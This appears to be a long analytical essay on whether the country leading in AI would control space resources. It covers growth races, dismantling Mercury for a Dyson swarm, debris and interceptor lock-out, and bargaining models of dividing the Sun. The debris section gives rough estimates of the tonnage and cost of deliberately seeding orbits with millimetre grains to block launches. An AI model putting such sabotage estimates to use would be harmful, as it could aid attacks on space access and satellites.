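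Davidson finds copying the most convincing objection. The leader has to discover new technology, while everyone else can study what it sells. Suppose copying raises the follower's constant a in the example. If it is 10% higher, the leader ends up with 85% instead of 91%. If it is 22% higher, the leader's share stays at 60% throughout. If it is 30% higher, the follower overtakes, and the leader has only 23% when it reaches 6,000. In reality there is less to copy as the follower catches up, so overtaking is less likely than this suggests, but fairly modest copying could still cancel the whole advantage of size.

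Davidson expects much of the leader's technology to spread abroad by default. American AI companies would compete to sell their services abroad, and if an American AI told German workers how to build better robots, the robots would be in Germany. Stopping this would take a large, coordinated effort, perhaps by a small group that had seized power in a coup, or by an alliance that extended today's export controls on chips. A commenter on *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world* instead expected leaks to stop, because AIs would do the sensitive work and few humans would know the secrets. On that view, even a small nation with a long enough head start could outgrow everyone, as long as nobody attacked it or imposed a severe embargo. The two views differ mainly on whether the leader would keep its best AI to itself, and Davidson's commercial argument seems stronger while several companies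 are competing.

The policies that matter most to this race are export controls, trade agreements and security at AI companies, none of which are space rules. If the leader blocks copying and reaches 99%, space rules apply to a world where only one party can do much in space, which is close to what the dependence thesis describes. If copying succeeds, several economies reach space with comparable strength.

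Copying could also separate control of AI from control of industry. Forethought's *When will AI transform the physical world?*, a conversation between Davidson and William MacAskill, considers whether an authoritarian country could lose the race to AGI and still achieve industrial dominance. If that happened, a forecast of who gets space based on control of AI alone would be badly wrong. That would count against the dependence thesis, but it wouldn't show that space rules matter.

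Growth also has a limit. Suppose neither economy in the example can exceed 6,000 on its own territory, even with the best possible technology. The leader reaches 6,000 first and stops, when the follower is at 569. The follower keeps growing under the same equation and reaches 6,000 in a quarter of the time the leader took to grow from 60 to 6,000. The leader's share falls from 91% to 50%.

Davidson makes the same point and, like MacAskill and Moorhouse, describes how the leader could avoid this problem by seizing resources in the solar system early. Less than a billionth of the Sun's energy reaches Earth, so a leader that took space resources in proportion to its output while it was far ahead could keep its lead permanently. Davidson leaves open whether a country with 60% of world output could go further and take over 90% of the solar system.

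Dividing the solar system when the leader is at its peak gives the leader 91% and the follower 9%, while waiting until the follower has caught up gives each 50%. A space rule that merely postponed all claims until then would move 41% of the resources to the follower without changing who controls the AI. But the leader would have to give up that 41% when it was strongest, knowing that its strength was about to fade. The growth equations contain no rules, so they can show how much is at stake but not whether the leader would comply.

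Binder argues that an agreement to forgo automation would fail, because any country that broke it would be vastly richer within a few years. Forethought's *How fast is post-AGI growth*, an interview with him, also covers why competition makes slow growth unstable. But countries would give up less by agreeing to postpone claims in space, since they could all go on growing at home.

### Dismantling Mercury

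The classic estimate of how fast industry could spread in space comes from *Eternity in six hours* (Armstrong and Sandberg, 2013). Armstrong and Sandberg wanted to show how easily a civilisation could send probes to every galaxy within reach, which makes it stranger that no aliens have visited us. The launches would need a great deal of power, so they worked out how to build a Dyson swarm from the planet Mercury.

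The project starts with one square kilometre of solar panels on Mercury. Machines use a tenth of the power to launch material into space, and the rest goes to breaking up and processing rock or is lost as waste. Half of the material is suitable for collectors, and making them and putting them in the right orbit takes five years. The collectors beam power back to Mercury at an overall efficiency of one third, and this power launches more material. Under these assumptions, the planet is gone in 31 years and 85 days, and most of the mass leaves in the last four years. Jordan Stone says 99% is mined in those four years.

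The energy requirement accounts for little of that time. Pulling Mercury apart against its own gravity takes 1.8 × 10^30 joules. The Sun puts out 3.8 × 10^26 watts, so its full output would do it in about 79 minutes, or about 40 hours with the losses that Armstrong and Sandberg assume. An early start matters so much because nearly all of the 31 years goes into growing from one square kilometre to a size at which the job is easy.

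Even a partly built swarm of solar collectors around the Sun would supply far more energy than people now use. Human energy use is equivalent to roughly 0.01% of the sunlight that reaches Earth, according to *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, or about 1.7 × 10^13 watts. A swarm that was 0.1% complete would collect 3.8 × 10^23 watts, about 22 billion times as much. At an efficiency of one third, it would deliver about 7 billion times as much energy as people now use. Stone gives 700 million for the same comparison, which is ten times too low at that efficiency.

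Armstrong and Sandberg asked what physics permits and didn't try to predict what anyone would build. A blog post, *Disassembling Mercury at High Temperature*, raises a serious problem with the final years of disassembly. If the Sun's whole output went to Mercury and ended up as heat, the surface would reach about 97,000 kelvin, while the most heat-resistant known material melts at around 4,000. By the post's method, lifting the planet would take about 50 years if machines had to keep the surface below 4,000 kelvin, and about 850 years if they had to keep it below 2,000 kelvin, roughly where the rock melts. The post suggests that builders could avoid much of this problem by using thinner collectors, which need less material, or by mining asteroids, which are small and spread out.

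A limit like this would help latecomers, because the first mover would spend most of the project waiting for Mercury to cool. A rival a few years behind could catch up if it had somewhere else to mine.

Stone has reworked the model to use asteroids instead of Mercury, place collectors closer to the Sun, include the cost of refining materials and change the construction times. The reworked model gives more than 20 but less than 60 years for a full swarm. Stone calls this range a subjective opinion and hasn't published the model, partly out of concern about advertising that a swarm might be easier to build than people thought. The range therefore deserves little weight. The general pattern of slow early growth and explosive growth at the end is more secure because almost any self-copying process has it.

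### What a late start costs

In Stone's version, the first mover has about 80 times its initial area of collectors four years after the feedback loop starts, and about 150 times after five. A rival that starts four years late must invest about 80 times as much to catch up, or $40 billion if the first mover spent $500 million. If the rival also invested only $500 million, and both grew at the same rate from then on, the first mover would have nearly 99% of the collectors.

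Shorter delays matter much less. Growing 80-fold in four years means roughly tripling each year on average, so a one-year delay leaves the first mover with about 75%, and a one-month delay with about 52%.

These shares would stay unequal, whereas they drifted back towards equality when each economy had its own ceiling on Earth. A slower country on Earth can fill its own land later, but there is only one Mercury and one Sun, so whoever is ahead once both are fully used keeps its larger share. A rule that reserved part of this common stock for latecomers would change the result directly, if the first mover obeyed it.

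One critic told Stone that delays of a year or more would not happen. Anyone with machines that can build a self-copying industry in space can presumably build one on Earth too, and every power with that technology would grow as fast as it could. Waiting a year would be like a country today choosing not to grow for a century. On this view, the measure to watch is total economic strength, and the swarm is just one part of it.

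The critic's point also weakens Stone's claim about the cost of catching up. If a rival's economy doubles every year, as in Binder's estimate, it is 16 times larger after four years. If the cost of catching up is 80 times higher by then, it has risen only fivefold as a share of the rival's output. A programme that would have cost 1% of output at the start would cost 5%, which is a lot, but a frightened government could afford it.

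If the critic is right, shares in space will roughly reflect industrial strength when the race begins. That would support the dependence thesis as a forecast, at least where whoever has the best AI also has the strongest industry. But several powers would then arrive at about the same time, and none could dominate the others. Stone points out that each could block the others' sunlight by building closer to the Sun. They would have strong reasons to agree on who may build where, and more than one agreement could suit them all.

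Stone answers that a first mover might hide its work by passing for an asteroid miner for years, with collectors so thin that telescopes on Earth would not see them edge-on. Stone gives this only about a 20% chance of working, and not for long. Another commenter doubted even that, arguing that getting from today's technology to a self-copying factory in deep space would take a research effort larger than the Apollo program.

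The length of the delay therefore depends partly on what rivals can see, and space rules can affect that. Suppose inspections or reporting requirements allowed a rival to discover the project after one year instead of four. Using the same figures, the first mover's share would fall from about 99% to 75% without any change in either side's AI. The Outer Space Treaty already opens stations on celestial bodies to visits on a reciprocal basis. Inspection rules depend less on compliance than limits on claims do, because refusing an inspection would itself warn rivals. But they help only if the rival can launch its own programme.

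### Whether Earth settles the contest first

Davidson suggested to Stone that growth on Earth might settle the contest before anyone needed to go to space. That could happen only if Earth has room for much more growth.

The energy figures suggest that Earth could support enough growth for the leader to pull far ahead. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* calculates that solar collectors on less than 2% of the oceans or deserts could supply 100 times today's energy use, and all the sunlight reaching Earth amounts to about 10,000 times today's use. In the worked example with an exponent of 1.5, the leader passes 99% when the two economies together have grown about 960-fold. If energy use rises in step with output, that is well below the 10,000-fold limit. With an exponent of 1.25, the leader would have about 96% by the time the two economies were using all of Earth's sunlight, while with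 exponential growth it would still have 60%.

So Davidson's doubt is well founded if growth accelerates sharply and copying is weak. Stone's 30% for the solar system would then be much too high, and space rules would matter only if the winner chose to respect them. But if growth is closer to Binder's estimate, or ideas spread easily, growth alone won't decide the contest on Earth, and who gets the Sun's energy will still be undecided when large-scale building in space begins.

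Stone also thinks that a weaker power could overtake a stronger one by moving to space first. If the weaker of the two economies, at 569, puts 10% of its output into self-copying industry in space, it invests about 57, while the stronger, at 6,000, invests 30 if it puts in 0.5%. If both investments then grow at the same rate, the weaker country ends up with about 65% of industry in space and becomes the stronger of the two once that industry dwarfs everything on Earth.

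The dependence thesis would clearly fail if the country with less AI power ended up with most of the Sun's energy, but the leader could prevent this by raising its own investment from 0.5% of output to 1%. Stone gives reasons why it might not, including a struggle for survival on Earth that leaves nothing to spare, reluctance to make such a large bet, and the weaker country's existing infrastructure in space. Stone also concedes that a country with a big enough advantage in intelligence on Earth might defeat the owner of a swarm. And a leader that noticed in time might try to stop the rival's launches by force, which *Could a first mover lock everyone out of outer space?* (Stone, Parrack and Moorhouse, 2026) treats as one way to cement a lead.

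In a more realistic version, the United States is the country that falls behind on Earth. Forethought's podcast episode *Space, AI, and US Launch Dominance (with Avi Parrack and Tom Davidson)* (2026) discusses whether a lead in space could make up for China pulling ahead in an industrial explosion. SpaceX could give the United States about 99% of the world's launch capacity once its Starship rocket is flying. An early start would also bring scarce orbital slots, more chances to learn from failures, and factories in space whose products don't have to be launched from Earth.

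Space rules could affect whether a weaker country overtakes a stronger one, though perhaps not in the way their supporters hope. A strong country could lose a lead it would otherwise have kept if it honoured a ban on large-scale building in space while a weaker rival cheated. The ban would then have shifted cosmic resources towards the country that broke it.

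## Engineering studies of lock-out: whether a leader could keep others out of space

Lock-out means that a first mover keeps rivals from reaching space or its best sites. A leader that could stop rivals from leaving Earth would not have to worry about a weaker country overtaking it in space and would have little reason to share anything there. If nobody can achieve lock-out, several powers will be building in space at once, and there will be competing claims for rules to settle.

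Stone and colleagues studied two ways a leader could keep others out of space. In soft lock-out, the leader takes scarce assets before its rivals can, which raises their costs without force. In hard lock-out, it destroys their rockets. The researchers put about 10% on a baseline case in which power in space mirrors power on Earth, about 85% on growth in space giving the first mover a big lead that a well-resourced follower could still close, and about 5% on a decisive strategic advantage. These estimates cover only advantages gained through space. A country could also win outright on Earth, as Davidson suggests, so the 5% is not the total chance that one actor ends up dominating everyone.

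### Taking the best places first

Some locations near Earth are much more useful than others. In certain orbits, a square metre of solar panel collects five to seven times as much usable energy as it would on the ground, so a leader might fill those orbits with data centres. On the Moon, the best sites cluster near the poles. Nobody has the area around the south pole to themselves yet, but it is getting crowded. *Can we avoid land-grabs on the Moon through physics and geology* (Mehta, 2026) lists the missions now heading there. China's Chang'e 7 and a joint Indian and Japanese rover are both due to land at about 89° south, and China's next lander, a European rover and several landers from the American company Blue Origin are planned for sites within a few degrees of it.

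Stone and colleagues estimate how much more a follower would pay if a leader got all the best places. If the leader's space industry cost about $1 trillion to build, a comparable one would cost the follower $49–73 billion more, or roughly 5–7%. An economy that doubles every year, as in Binder's estimate, grows by that percentage in about a month. Stone and colleagues conclude that soft lock-out could help a leader entrench an early lead but would fall far short of keeping anyone out.

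This result is a problem for both sides of the dispute. A leader can't turn early occupation into exclusive control, so several parties remain, as the independent-lever view requires. But if a follower loses only 5–7% by missing out on every one of the best places, then rules about orbital slots or safety zones around lunar bases can't be worth much more than that. The rules that get the most attention today may be among the least important for the final division.

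However, the estimate covers only assets that have tolerable substitutes, such as a data centre's orbit, which could be swapped for a slightly worse one. The Sun has no substitute, so rules on sharing its light could matter far more than rules on lunar craters.

### Debris as a barrier

A cruder way to close off space would be to fill the orbits around Earth with junk. Moorhouse worked through this idea in Forethought's *Space Debris and Launch Denial* (2025), which he presents as a rough research note. A rocket leaving Earth has to cross the band between about 250 and 1,250 km up, where most debris is. The number of fatal collisions to expect on the way is

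expected collisions = density of debris × cross-section of the rocket × relative speed × time in the band

To estimate the first and third terms together, Moorhouse uses the rate at which debris disables satellites today, which comes to about 10⁻¹¹ fatal hits per square metre per second. A rocket with a cross-section of 100 square metres that takes 500 seconds to cross the band should then expect

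10⁻¹¹ × 100 × 500 = 5 × 10⁻⁷ collisions

or one lost rocket in two million launches. The risk is so small because the rocket spends only minutes in a region where satellites spend years. Moorhouse compares it to running across a motorway at a random moment instead of driving along it for days.

Debris could multiply without anyone intending it. In what engineers call Kessler syndrome, collisions create fragments that cause more collisions. Moorhouse models it with

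dN/dt = L − λN + βN²

where N is the number of objects in low orbit, L is the number launched each year, λ is the share that leaves orbit each year and β measures how often objects collide. The number of objects can settle down only if L is at most λ²/4β. With β at one in a million and 5% of objects leaving each year, the limit is 625 launches a year. The world put about 3,000 objects into space in 2024, so debris would run away. If 12% left each year, the limit would be 3,600, and the total would level off at around 35,000. A rule that made operators bring down old satellites could make that difference by itself.

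Even a runaway build-up of debris would not trap anyone on Earth. Moorhouse's simplest estimate is that it would make launches 100 to 1,000 times as dangerous as today. He then allows for fragments breaking each other into the deadliest sizes and for fifty times as much mass in orbit. From the resulting range he picks a factor of 500,000, towards the pessimistic end, which gives 0.25 expected collisions per launch. If collisions are independent, the chance of having none is e^(−0.25), or about 78%. (The note misprints the exponent as −1, which would give 37%.) A country would have to launch about 1.28 rockets for each one that got through, raising its costs by about 28%. Satellites in low orbit would fare much worse.

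Deliberate sabotage is more worrying, because an attacker could choose the size of the fragments. Grains about 1 mm across cause the most hits per tonne. Moorhouse calculates that 6,000 tonnes of them would cause ten expected collisions per launch, and 60,000 tonnes a hundred. Correcting two partly offsetting errors doubles these masses. He lost a factor of ten when converting kilograms to tonnes, and he counted only the rocket's 1,000 km climb, although debris passing at about 10 km/s raises the relative distance to about 5,000 km.

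| Case | Expected collisions per launch | Chance of getting through |
|---|---|---|
| Today | 0.0000005 | 99.99995% |
| Accidental runaway, pessimistic | 0.005 | 99.5% |
| Accidental runaway with 50 times the mass | 0.25 | 78% |
| 12,000 tonnes of 1 mm grains | 10 | 0.005% |
| 120,000 tonnes of 1 mm grains | 100 | practically zero |

If each launch faced ten expected collisions, a country would need about 15,000 launches for an even chance that at least one succeeded. Yet launching 12,000 tonnes would take only about 80 flights of SpaceX's Starship and cost $12 billion at the $1,000 per kilogram that Moorhouse assumes, which a large state could afford.

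Shielding would probably get a rocket through the debris. The chance of getting through falls exponentially with the expected number of fatal collisions, and a shield that stops 99% of fragments divides that number by a hundred. If a rocket would otherwise expect ten fatal collisions, the shield reduces that to 0.1 and raises the chance of success from almost nothing to 90%. The usual design, a Whipple shield, has a thin outer sheet that shatters the fragment and a thicker wall behind it that catches the spray. To stop a 1 cm piece of aluminium moving at 10 km/s, the wall has to be somewhat less than a centimetre thick. Moorhouse puts the weight at about 10 tons for a rocket the size of a Falcon 9, some of which the tank walls already provide. If the outer sheet failed to shatter the fragment, the rocket would need 4.6 cm of solid aluminium weighing about 75 tons, more than twice the weight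 of the empty rocket.

The table seems to overstate the danger to rockets, because the lightest grains are also the easiest to stop. By the formula that Moorhouse uses for solid aluminium, about 4 mm of metal stops a 1 mm grain, and rocket tanks are already around 5 mm thick, though engines and other exposed parts may be more delicate. To force rockets to carry heavy shields, the attacker would need fragments closer to 1 cm across. Each of those weighs a thousand times as much as a 1 mm grain, so the same number of hits would take about 12 million tonnes of fragments.

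A debris barrier would also block the attacker's own rockets, so it would work as lock-out only for someone who already had an industry beyond Earth that could survive and grow without supplies from Earth. Moorhouse doubts that even such an attacker would succeed. Fine debris falls out of orbit within days to months at the altitudes that matter, so the attacker would have to keep replacing it from launch sites that other countries could bomb. Launching from the Moon takes much less energy per kilogram (about 2.8 megajoules to escape its gravity, against 32 to reach low orbit from Earth), but the material would fly straight past Earth unless something slowed it down. Slowing it in the upper atmosphere would take perhaps three to six months, during which everyone could see it coming, and most loose grains would be lost.

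Moorhouse thinks shielded rockets will more likely than not be able to get through debris, and Stone and colleagues treat debris as an ineffective means of lock-out. Debris would still be effective at destroying satellites, including those that countries use to check whether others are complying with arms control. It would be fairly easy to inspect payloads for thousands of tonnes of sand, so a ban on launching sand as debris could work without much trust between countries.

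### Shooting rockets down

Interceptors are a more serious threat to a follower's access. The United States is already planning them for Golden Dome, a system meant to destroy nuclear missiles during their boost phase, the few minutes after launch when their engines are still burning. The US Air Force started a programme for such interceptors in 1961, and the Reagan administration revived it in the 1980s, according to the Foreign Policy Research Institute's report *Nothing New Under the Golden Dome* (2026). Interceptors on land, at sea or in the air can't reach a missile in time from a safe base, according to *The "Golden Dome"*, a 2026 talk at a meeting of the American Physical Society. Interceptors in orbit pass over every country several times a day.

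A rocket carrying cargo to space looks much like a missile to an interceptor, and in some ways it is an easier target because it is large, burns for longer, and launches from a known site. A system that could stop even a modest number of missiles could therefore stop ordinary launches too.

Coverage is expensive because satellites in low orbit can't hover over a launch site, so most of the fleet is out of range at any moment. Planners call the fraction that can reach a given launch the absentee ratio. Suppose an interceptor can reach any rocket within 600 km of the point beneath it. That circle is about 1/450 of the Earth's surface, so it takes around 450 evenly spread interceptors to have one in range on average. If the rocket burns long enough to double that reach, about 113 are enough. These figures are illustrative, and a real fleet would need spares.

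The same fleet covers every launch site in the world, so covering a new site in another country takes almost no extra interceptors. But if a rival launches ten rockets at once from one place, the leader needs ten interceptors within reach, which requires about 4,500 in orbit. It is therefore much easier for a leader to stop occasional launches than to stop a determined rival with a lot of rockets.

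Stone and colleagues estimate that a system to attempt hard lock-out would cost about $150–390 billion to set up and $0.6–1.6 trillion over 20 years. They use existing launch and hardware costs and size the fleet for today's fixed launch sites. The 20-year cost is about four times the setup cost, roughly consistent with replacing the whole fleet every five years. Spread evenly, it comes to $30–80 billion a year, less than a tenth of what the United States spends on defence. Golden Dome is expected to cost about $1.2 trillion over 20 years, within the same range. The United States could therefore build most of what it needs for lock-out without having decided to pursue it.

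Sizing the interceptor fleet for today's launch sites probably understates the cost of lock-out. A rival that expected to face interceptors would build more pads, launch from ships and keep rockets ready to launch at the same time. It could also attack the fleet. The interceptors would need protection against hacking, jamming, lasers and orbital weapons, according to Patrick Binning, an engineer quoted in Breaking Defense's *Golden Dome SBIs will need to be defended from adversary attack* (2025). FPRI's *Nuclear Weapons in Space* (2025) describes China's investment in anti-satellite weapons and an orbital bombardment system to get past such defences. China may soon have more options, since Heffernan's *Space has been weaponised* (2026) relays a Reuters report that it fired a weapon from a satellite at a missile in late October.

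A leader that lost some interceptors could still keep others out of space if it replaced them quickly. A War on the Rocks article makes this argument about satellites in general, and predicts that faster replacement will make anti-satellite weapons matter less and less. Gilbert, Bazilian and Matisek (2026), in *The myth of the space Pearl Harbor*, likewise expect a war in space to be a long war of attrition that favours whoever can keep launching. That would help the United States, which has a large share of the world's launch capacity, though they also warn that it relies on few suppliers and buys slowly. Dependence on launches would also make American launch sites the obvious targets. If a rival bombed them, the conflict would become a war on Earth between nuclear powers, in which a lead in orbit would matter much less.

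Self-copying industry could make lock-out decisive, because a leader left alone in space could outgrow everyone. But it also makes lock-out harder to enforce, because a rival might need to get only one good payload through. If the interceptors destroy 95% of rockets, the chance that at least one of 20 survives is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%. If one did, the leader would have to find and destroy its payload in space, or accept a small competitor that could grow as fast as the leader. Against a rival that has to ship everything from Earth, stopping 95% of launches would be nearly as good as stopping all of them.

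### What the 5% depends on

Hard lock-out, as Stone and colleagues describe it, is decisive only if the leader can keep its interceptors working while AI improves everyone's weapons. During the same period, the leader's industry in space must survive, stay supplied and grow into an industrial explosion. Their cost estimates start from real prices, but the 5% is a judgement about whether all of this would happen.

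A 5% chance that a leader gains a decisive advantage could mainly reflect the difficulty of the engineering or the leader's reluctance to attempt lock-out. If the leader is 90% likely to try and the attempt has a 5.6% chance of succeeding, the overall chance is about 5%, and rivals are safe mainly because the engineering is hard. The overall chance is also 5% if the leader is only 10% likely to try but would succeed half the time. In that second case, anything that changed the leader's willingness to try, such as a treaty or the fear of a hostile coalition, could change the outcome a great deal. Raising the chance of an attempt from 10% to 40% would raise the chance of a decisive advantage from 5% to 20%.

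On the Forethought podcast, Parrack predicted that the United States would build the capability to keep others out of space but refrain from using it. There are good reasons to refrain. Shooting down another country's peaceful rocket would be an act of war, and a fleet that can stop rockets also threatens the missiles other countries rely on to deter a nuclear attack. A frightened rival might strike before the fleet was complete. But these reasons come from the balance of power and don't require any space rule, so a defender of the dependence thesis can accept them all.

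They also depend on circumstances that AI could change. If AI gave a leader a reliable defence against retaliation, the leader would have much less to fear from shooting down rockets. Its restraint might not last, and Parrack's prediction would be a poor guide to its behaviour.

Current rules do little to prevent this capability from emerging. The Outer Space Treaty forbids nuclear weapons in orbit but not interceptors, although using interceptors against peaceful launches would clearly violate the treaty's promise of free access. Project Ploughshares' *Freedom in outer space at risk* warns that without clear rules, access to space could become restricted and no longer guaranteed by international law.

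A limit on the number of interceptors could allow followers to reach space, contrary to the dependence thesis, but it would have to take effect early. While a leader is still launching hundreds of satellites, rivals can count them and have time to respond, so the leader has something to lose by cheating. It has much less to lose once the fleet is working. The case for arms control in orbit is therefore strongest before anyone could enforce a lock-out, but a limit agreed then would also interfere with missile defence, which the United States wants for other reasons.

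Interceptors could be used to enforce rules as well as break them. An essay from the Hoover Institution argues for orbital weapons that could control access to space, and compares this to the wartime practice of requiring ships to carry certificates or risk being sunk. The essay is about American control, but the same system could in principle stop only launches that had skipped an agreed inspection. Access to space would then depend on the terms of the certificate. Those terms would matter little if the leader could rewrite them at will, but they could matter a lot if breaking its own scheme would unite everyone else against it.

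Without any such scheme, a leader might prefer to sell other countries access to space. Moalem (2026) points out in *Spacepower without ownership* that most countries already fight with space systems that someone else controls. A country that rents room on the leader's rockets has access to space only as long as the leader allows it. Renting out access looks less like lock-out than shooting down rockets does, but it could leave the followers owning just as little in space.

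Rules could make the most difference in the 85% case. A "recoverable" outcome could still be a very unequal division, since Stone's figures for late starts show how quickly catching up becomes harder. Inspections or limits on early claims could decide whether a follower recovers, provided that the leader complied or the follower could punish it for cheating.

### Attack and defence between stars

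Military planners tend to think attackers have the advantage in space near Earth, understandably, since satellites follow predictable paths and have little protection. In *First Mover Typology for the Space Domain*, McClintock, Langeland and Spirtas mention this perception among the reasons to be careful with claims that moving first gives an advantage, since people often make such claims without defining moving first.

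Stone argues in *3 stages of competition for the long term future*, much as MacAskill and Moorhouse do, that the advantage shifts to the defender in conflicts between stars. The main reason is distance. An attacker has to carry everything it needs across several light years and then slow down, while the defender can use a whole star's energy and all the matter around it. The defender also has time to build, so an attacker that sets out a few years late would face a far larger industry than it expected. Even small objects in the attacker's path would be dangerous, since hitting a one-milligram grain at 99% of the speed of light releases as much energy as about 130 tonnes of TNT. Dust might therefore work well as a barrier around another star if the defender could predict the attacker's path, although it would work poorly around Earth.

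The same physics also gives attackers some advantage. A one-kilogram projectile at that speed carries about 130 megatons of energy and travels almost as fast as the light that would reveal its launch, so a defender ten light years away would get about five weeks' warning. Such an attack might destroy a settlement but wouldn't capture it, and an attacker that wants the star's resources gains little by destroying the machines that collect them. "Defence wins" should therefore mean only that whoever holds a star can keep others from taking it easily. It doesn't rule out attacks by someone who only wants to deny the star to its owner.

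If Stone is right, no later shift in power can redistribute the stars, which supports the dependence thesis if a single actor controls every launch. If several actors can launch, a pause on probes like the one MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest, or a rule about which stars each party may aim for, would have permanent effects, because a party could profit from breaking it only early on, when the others are still close enough to respond. A rule to govern the settlements later would be nearly hopeless. In *A nightwatchman on every probe* (Forethought), Oscar Delaney and Mia Taylor argue that no central authority could punish violations across millions of light years. They propose that every probe leaving the solar system carry a superintelligent AI strong enough to dominate the colony it founds, with orders to enforce a narrow common code and to copy itself into every probe the colony sends onward.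 They acknowledge that a mistake in the code could become permanent and that identical AIs could all fail in the same way. Their proposal also requires someone to inspect every probe before it leaves, which is possible only while all launches still start from one solar system.

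## Bargaining theory: how much room power leaves for rules

If several actors can reach space and none can keep the others out, they have to divide it. Each can threaten to fight if it gets too little. Political scientists have long studied how far such threats determine who gets what, mostly with disputes over land in mind.

Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist Explanations for War*, asked why states ever fight, given that both sides lose something by fighting. In his example, two players have $100 to divide. They can fight over it, which costs each of them $20 and gives each an even chance of winning the whole sum. Fighting is then worth 0.5 × 100 − 20 = $30 to each, so both prefer any split that gives each more than $30. The bargaining range is the set of divisions that every party prefers to fighting, which here means every split between 30–70 and 70–30.

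### Power moves the range, and waste sets its width

Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, uses a version that suits space better, in which fighting destroys part of the prize. Suppose the stronger side would win with probability p and fighting would destroy a fraction c of the resources. The stronger side can expect p(1 − c) from a fight and the weaker side (1 − p)(1 − c). The weaker side's share under a peaceful deal must therefore lie between

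(1 − p)(1 − c) and 1 − p(1 − c)

The weaker side would rather fight than accept a share below the lower figure, and the stronger side would rather fight than let it have a share above the higher one. The gap between the two figures is exactly c.

| Stronger side's chance of winning (p) | Fraction destroyed (c) | Least the weaker side accepts | Most the stronger side concedes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 0.4 | 18% | 58% |
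| 0.7 | 0.1 | 27% | 37% |
| 0.95 | 0.4 | 3% | 43% |
| 0.95 | 0.1 | 4.5% | 14.5% |
| 0.99 | 0.01 | 1% | 2% |

With p at 0.7 and c at 0.4, a rule of equal shares can hold even though one side is stronger, because 50% lies inside the bargaining range. With p at 0.95 and c at 0.1, the stronger side would rather fight than accept equal shares. A rule could still decide whether the weaker side gets 5% or 14%, a difference that amounts to vast resources but constrains the stronger side little.

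Power determines where the range of possible settlements lies, and how much a war would destroy determines how wide it is. The dependence thesis therefore relies more on war destroying little than on lopsided power. If the stronger side has a 70% chance of winning and war would destroy almost nothing, the weaker side gets about 30% and no rule can change that. If the stronger side has a 95% chance of winning but war would destroy 40% of everything, the weaker side could hold anything from 3% to 43%.

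The two sides may also suffer very different losses from war. In Fearon's model, the most that the stronger side will concede depends on its own losses but not on the other side's. If it has a 70% chance of winning and would lose the equivalent of 2% of the prize by fighting, it will concede at most 32%. AI that let the stronger side fight with little damage to itself would therefore weaken rules even if it didn't improve that side's odds of winning.

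### What a war over the Sun would waste

War can ruin farmland but not the Sun, which should shine for about another five billion years. If fighting stopped everyone from using its light for ten years, about two billionths of the total would be wasted. Unless the war could do permanent damage, c is close to zero for someone who values all that light equally, whenever it arrives, which would leave almost no room for rules.

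Few governments think like that. Fearon measures the cost of war, c, relative to what a state hopes to gain, so a state that cares little about the prize has a high c even if the fighting does little damage. A nuclear war over distant stars would have a very high c for a president who mostly cares about the next few decades on Earth, but its c could be close to zero for an AI with a very long view. This is awkward for the independent-lever view, because the actors who care most about cosmic resources may be the hardest to restrain with rules.

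Caution leaves both sides some room to bargain even when fighting wastes nothing. Suppose both value a share by its square root, as in the earlier example of a deal between two countries racing to superintelligence. With p at 0.7 and c at zero, the stronger side would accept a guaranteed 49% rather than fight, and the weaker side would accept 9%, so a deal could give the weaker side anything from 9% to 51%. With p at 0.95, the range is 0.25% to 9.75%. As p approaches 1 and c approaches zero, the range vanishes even for cautious parties, so the dependence thesis is strongest when victory is nearly certain and fighting wastes almost nothing.

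### How a rule could pick a point

A range of 18% to 58% doesn't determine where in the range the parties will end up. In Powell's model, a state can credibly threaten war only if it expects to get more from war than it already has. If the stronger side expects 42% from fighting, neither side has a reason to fight when the stronger side already holds 50%, or when it holds 82%. Both divisions are stable under the same balance of power, so whatever puts one in place rather than the other determines who gets 32% of the resources.

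A rule could do this by making one division the obvious choice. In *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960), the economist Thomas Schelling argued that people who need to agree often settle on whatever option stands out, such as a river as a border or an even split. A treaty that everyone has already signed stands out in the same way.

However, there is no existing division of the Sun to defend. A leader that moved first could take 82% and leave the weaker side to choose between keeping 18% and fighting for an expected 18%. The weaker side could take 58% in the same way if it moved first. Moving first therefore gains either side an extra 40% of the resources, and the side with the better AI will probably be faster.

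The leader has more reason to hold back if the resources become available gradually. Suppose new collectors come into use every year, and a rule gives each side half of them. If the leader takes 82% one year, it gains 32%. The weaker side then stops cooperating, and from the next year on the two fight over the resources, which gives the leader 42% on average instead of 50%. It has gained 32% once and loses 8% in every later year. If it values each year's resources at a fraction δ of the previous year's, it will keep to the rule when

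0.08 × δ/(1 − δ) ≥ 0.32

which means that δ must be at least 0.8. A rule that gave the weaker side 30% would need a δ of only 0.3. In general, the δ needed equals how far up the range the rule puts the weaker side's share, so modest rules survive more impatience than generous ones.

The argument fails if everyone can see when the last big gain will come. In Armstrong and Sandberg's scheme for taking Mercury apart, most of the planet's mass leaves in the last four years. A leader that had shared fairly until then could take the rest and lose nothing afterwards. The weaker side would foresee this and might not cooperate in the first place. Rules should therefore work better for sunlight, which keeps coming, than for a planet that people can use up.

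A defender of the dependence thesis can also object that bargaining skill, not rules, determines where in the bargaining range the sides settle. If they evenly split what they save by not fighting, the weaker side gets 38%, and they don't need a treaty to work that out. But the result depends heavily on procedure. In the simplest version of Powell's game, one side makes a single offer that the other can only accept or reject. The weaker side gets 18% if the stronger side makes the offer and 58% if it makes the offer itself. Space rules can decide who proposes, who can veto, and what happens if talks fail, although a strong leader might ignore a procedure it expected to lose under.

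### Racing instead of fighting

Rivals can waste resources without firing a shot. In one simple model, two equal players each own half of a galaxy and compete for a second galaxy of the same size. Each burns some of what it owns to send out ships, and its share of the second galaxy equals its share of the total effort. If player A burns e_A and player B burns e_B, A ends up with

(0.5 − e_A) + e_A/(e_A + e_B)

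A increases its effort until burning a little more would gain it only as much as it burns. Since the players are identical, both stop at 0.25, which is half of each player's original property. They split the second galaxy evenly, so each finishes with 0.75. If they had agreed on an even split without racing, each would have finished with 1.

A rule against racing would therefore save a quarter of everything, but it wouldn't change the division, since each player gets half either way. This is consistent with the dependence thesis, which is about who gets what, but it shows that rules could matter a great deal even if the thesis were true. The rule would be hard to keep, because if B burned nothing, A could take the whole second galaxy with a tiny effort and finish with almost 1.5.

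Unequal players would have more to argue about. Suppose A owns 90% of the first galaxy and B owns 10%. B burns everything it has, A burns about 0.22 of a galaxy, and B wins about 32% of the second galaxy. B would refuse a rule that divided the second galaxy 90–10, because it would do worse under that rule. Both would prefer any agreement that gave B between 22% and 53% to burning their resources. They could use a rule to choose a point in that range, just as they could when the alternative was war.

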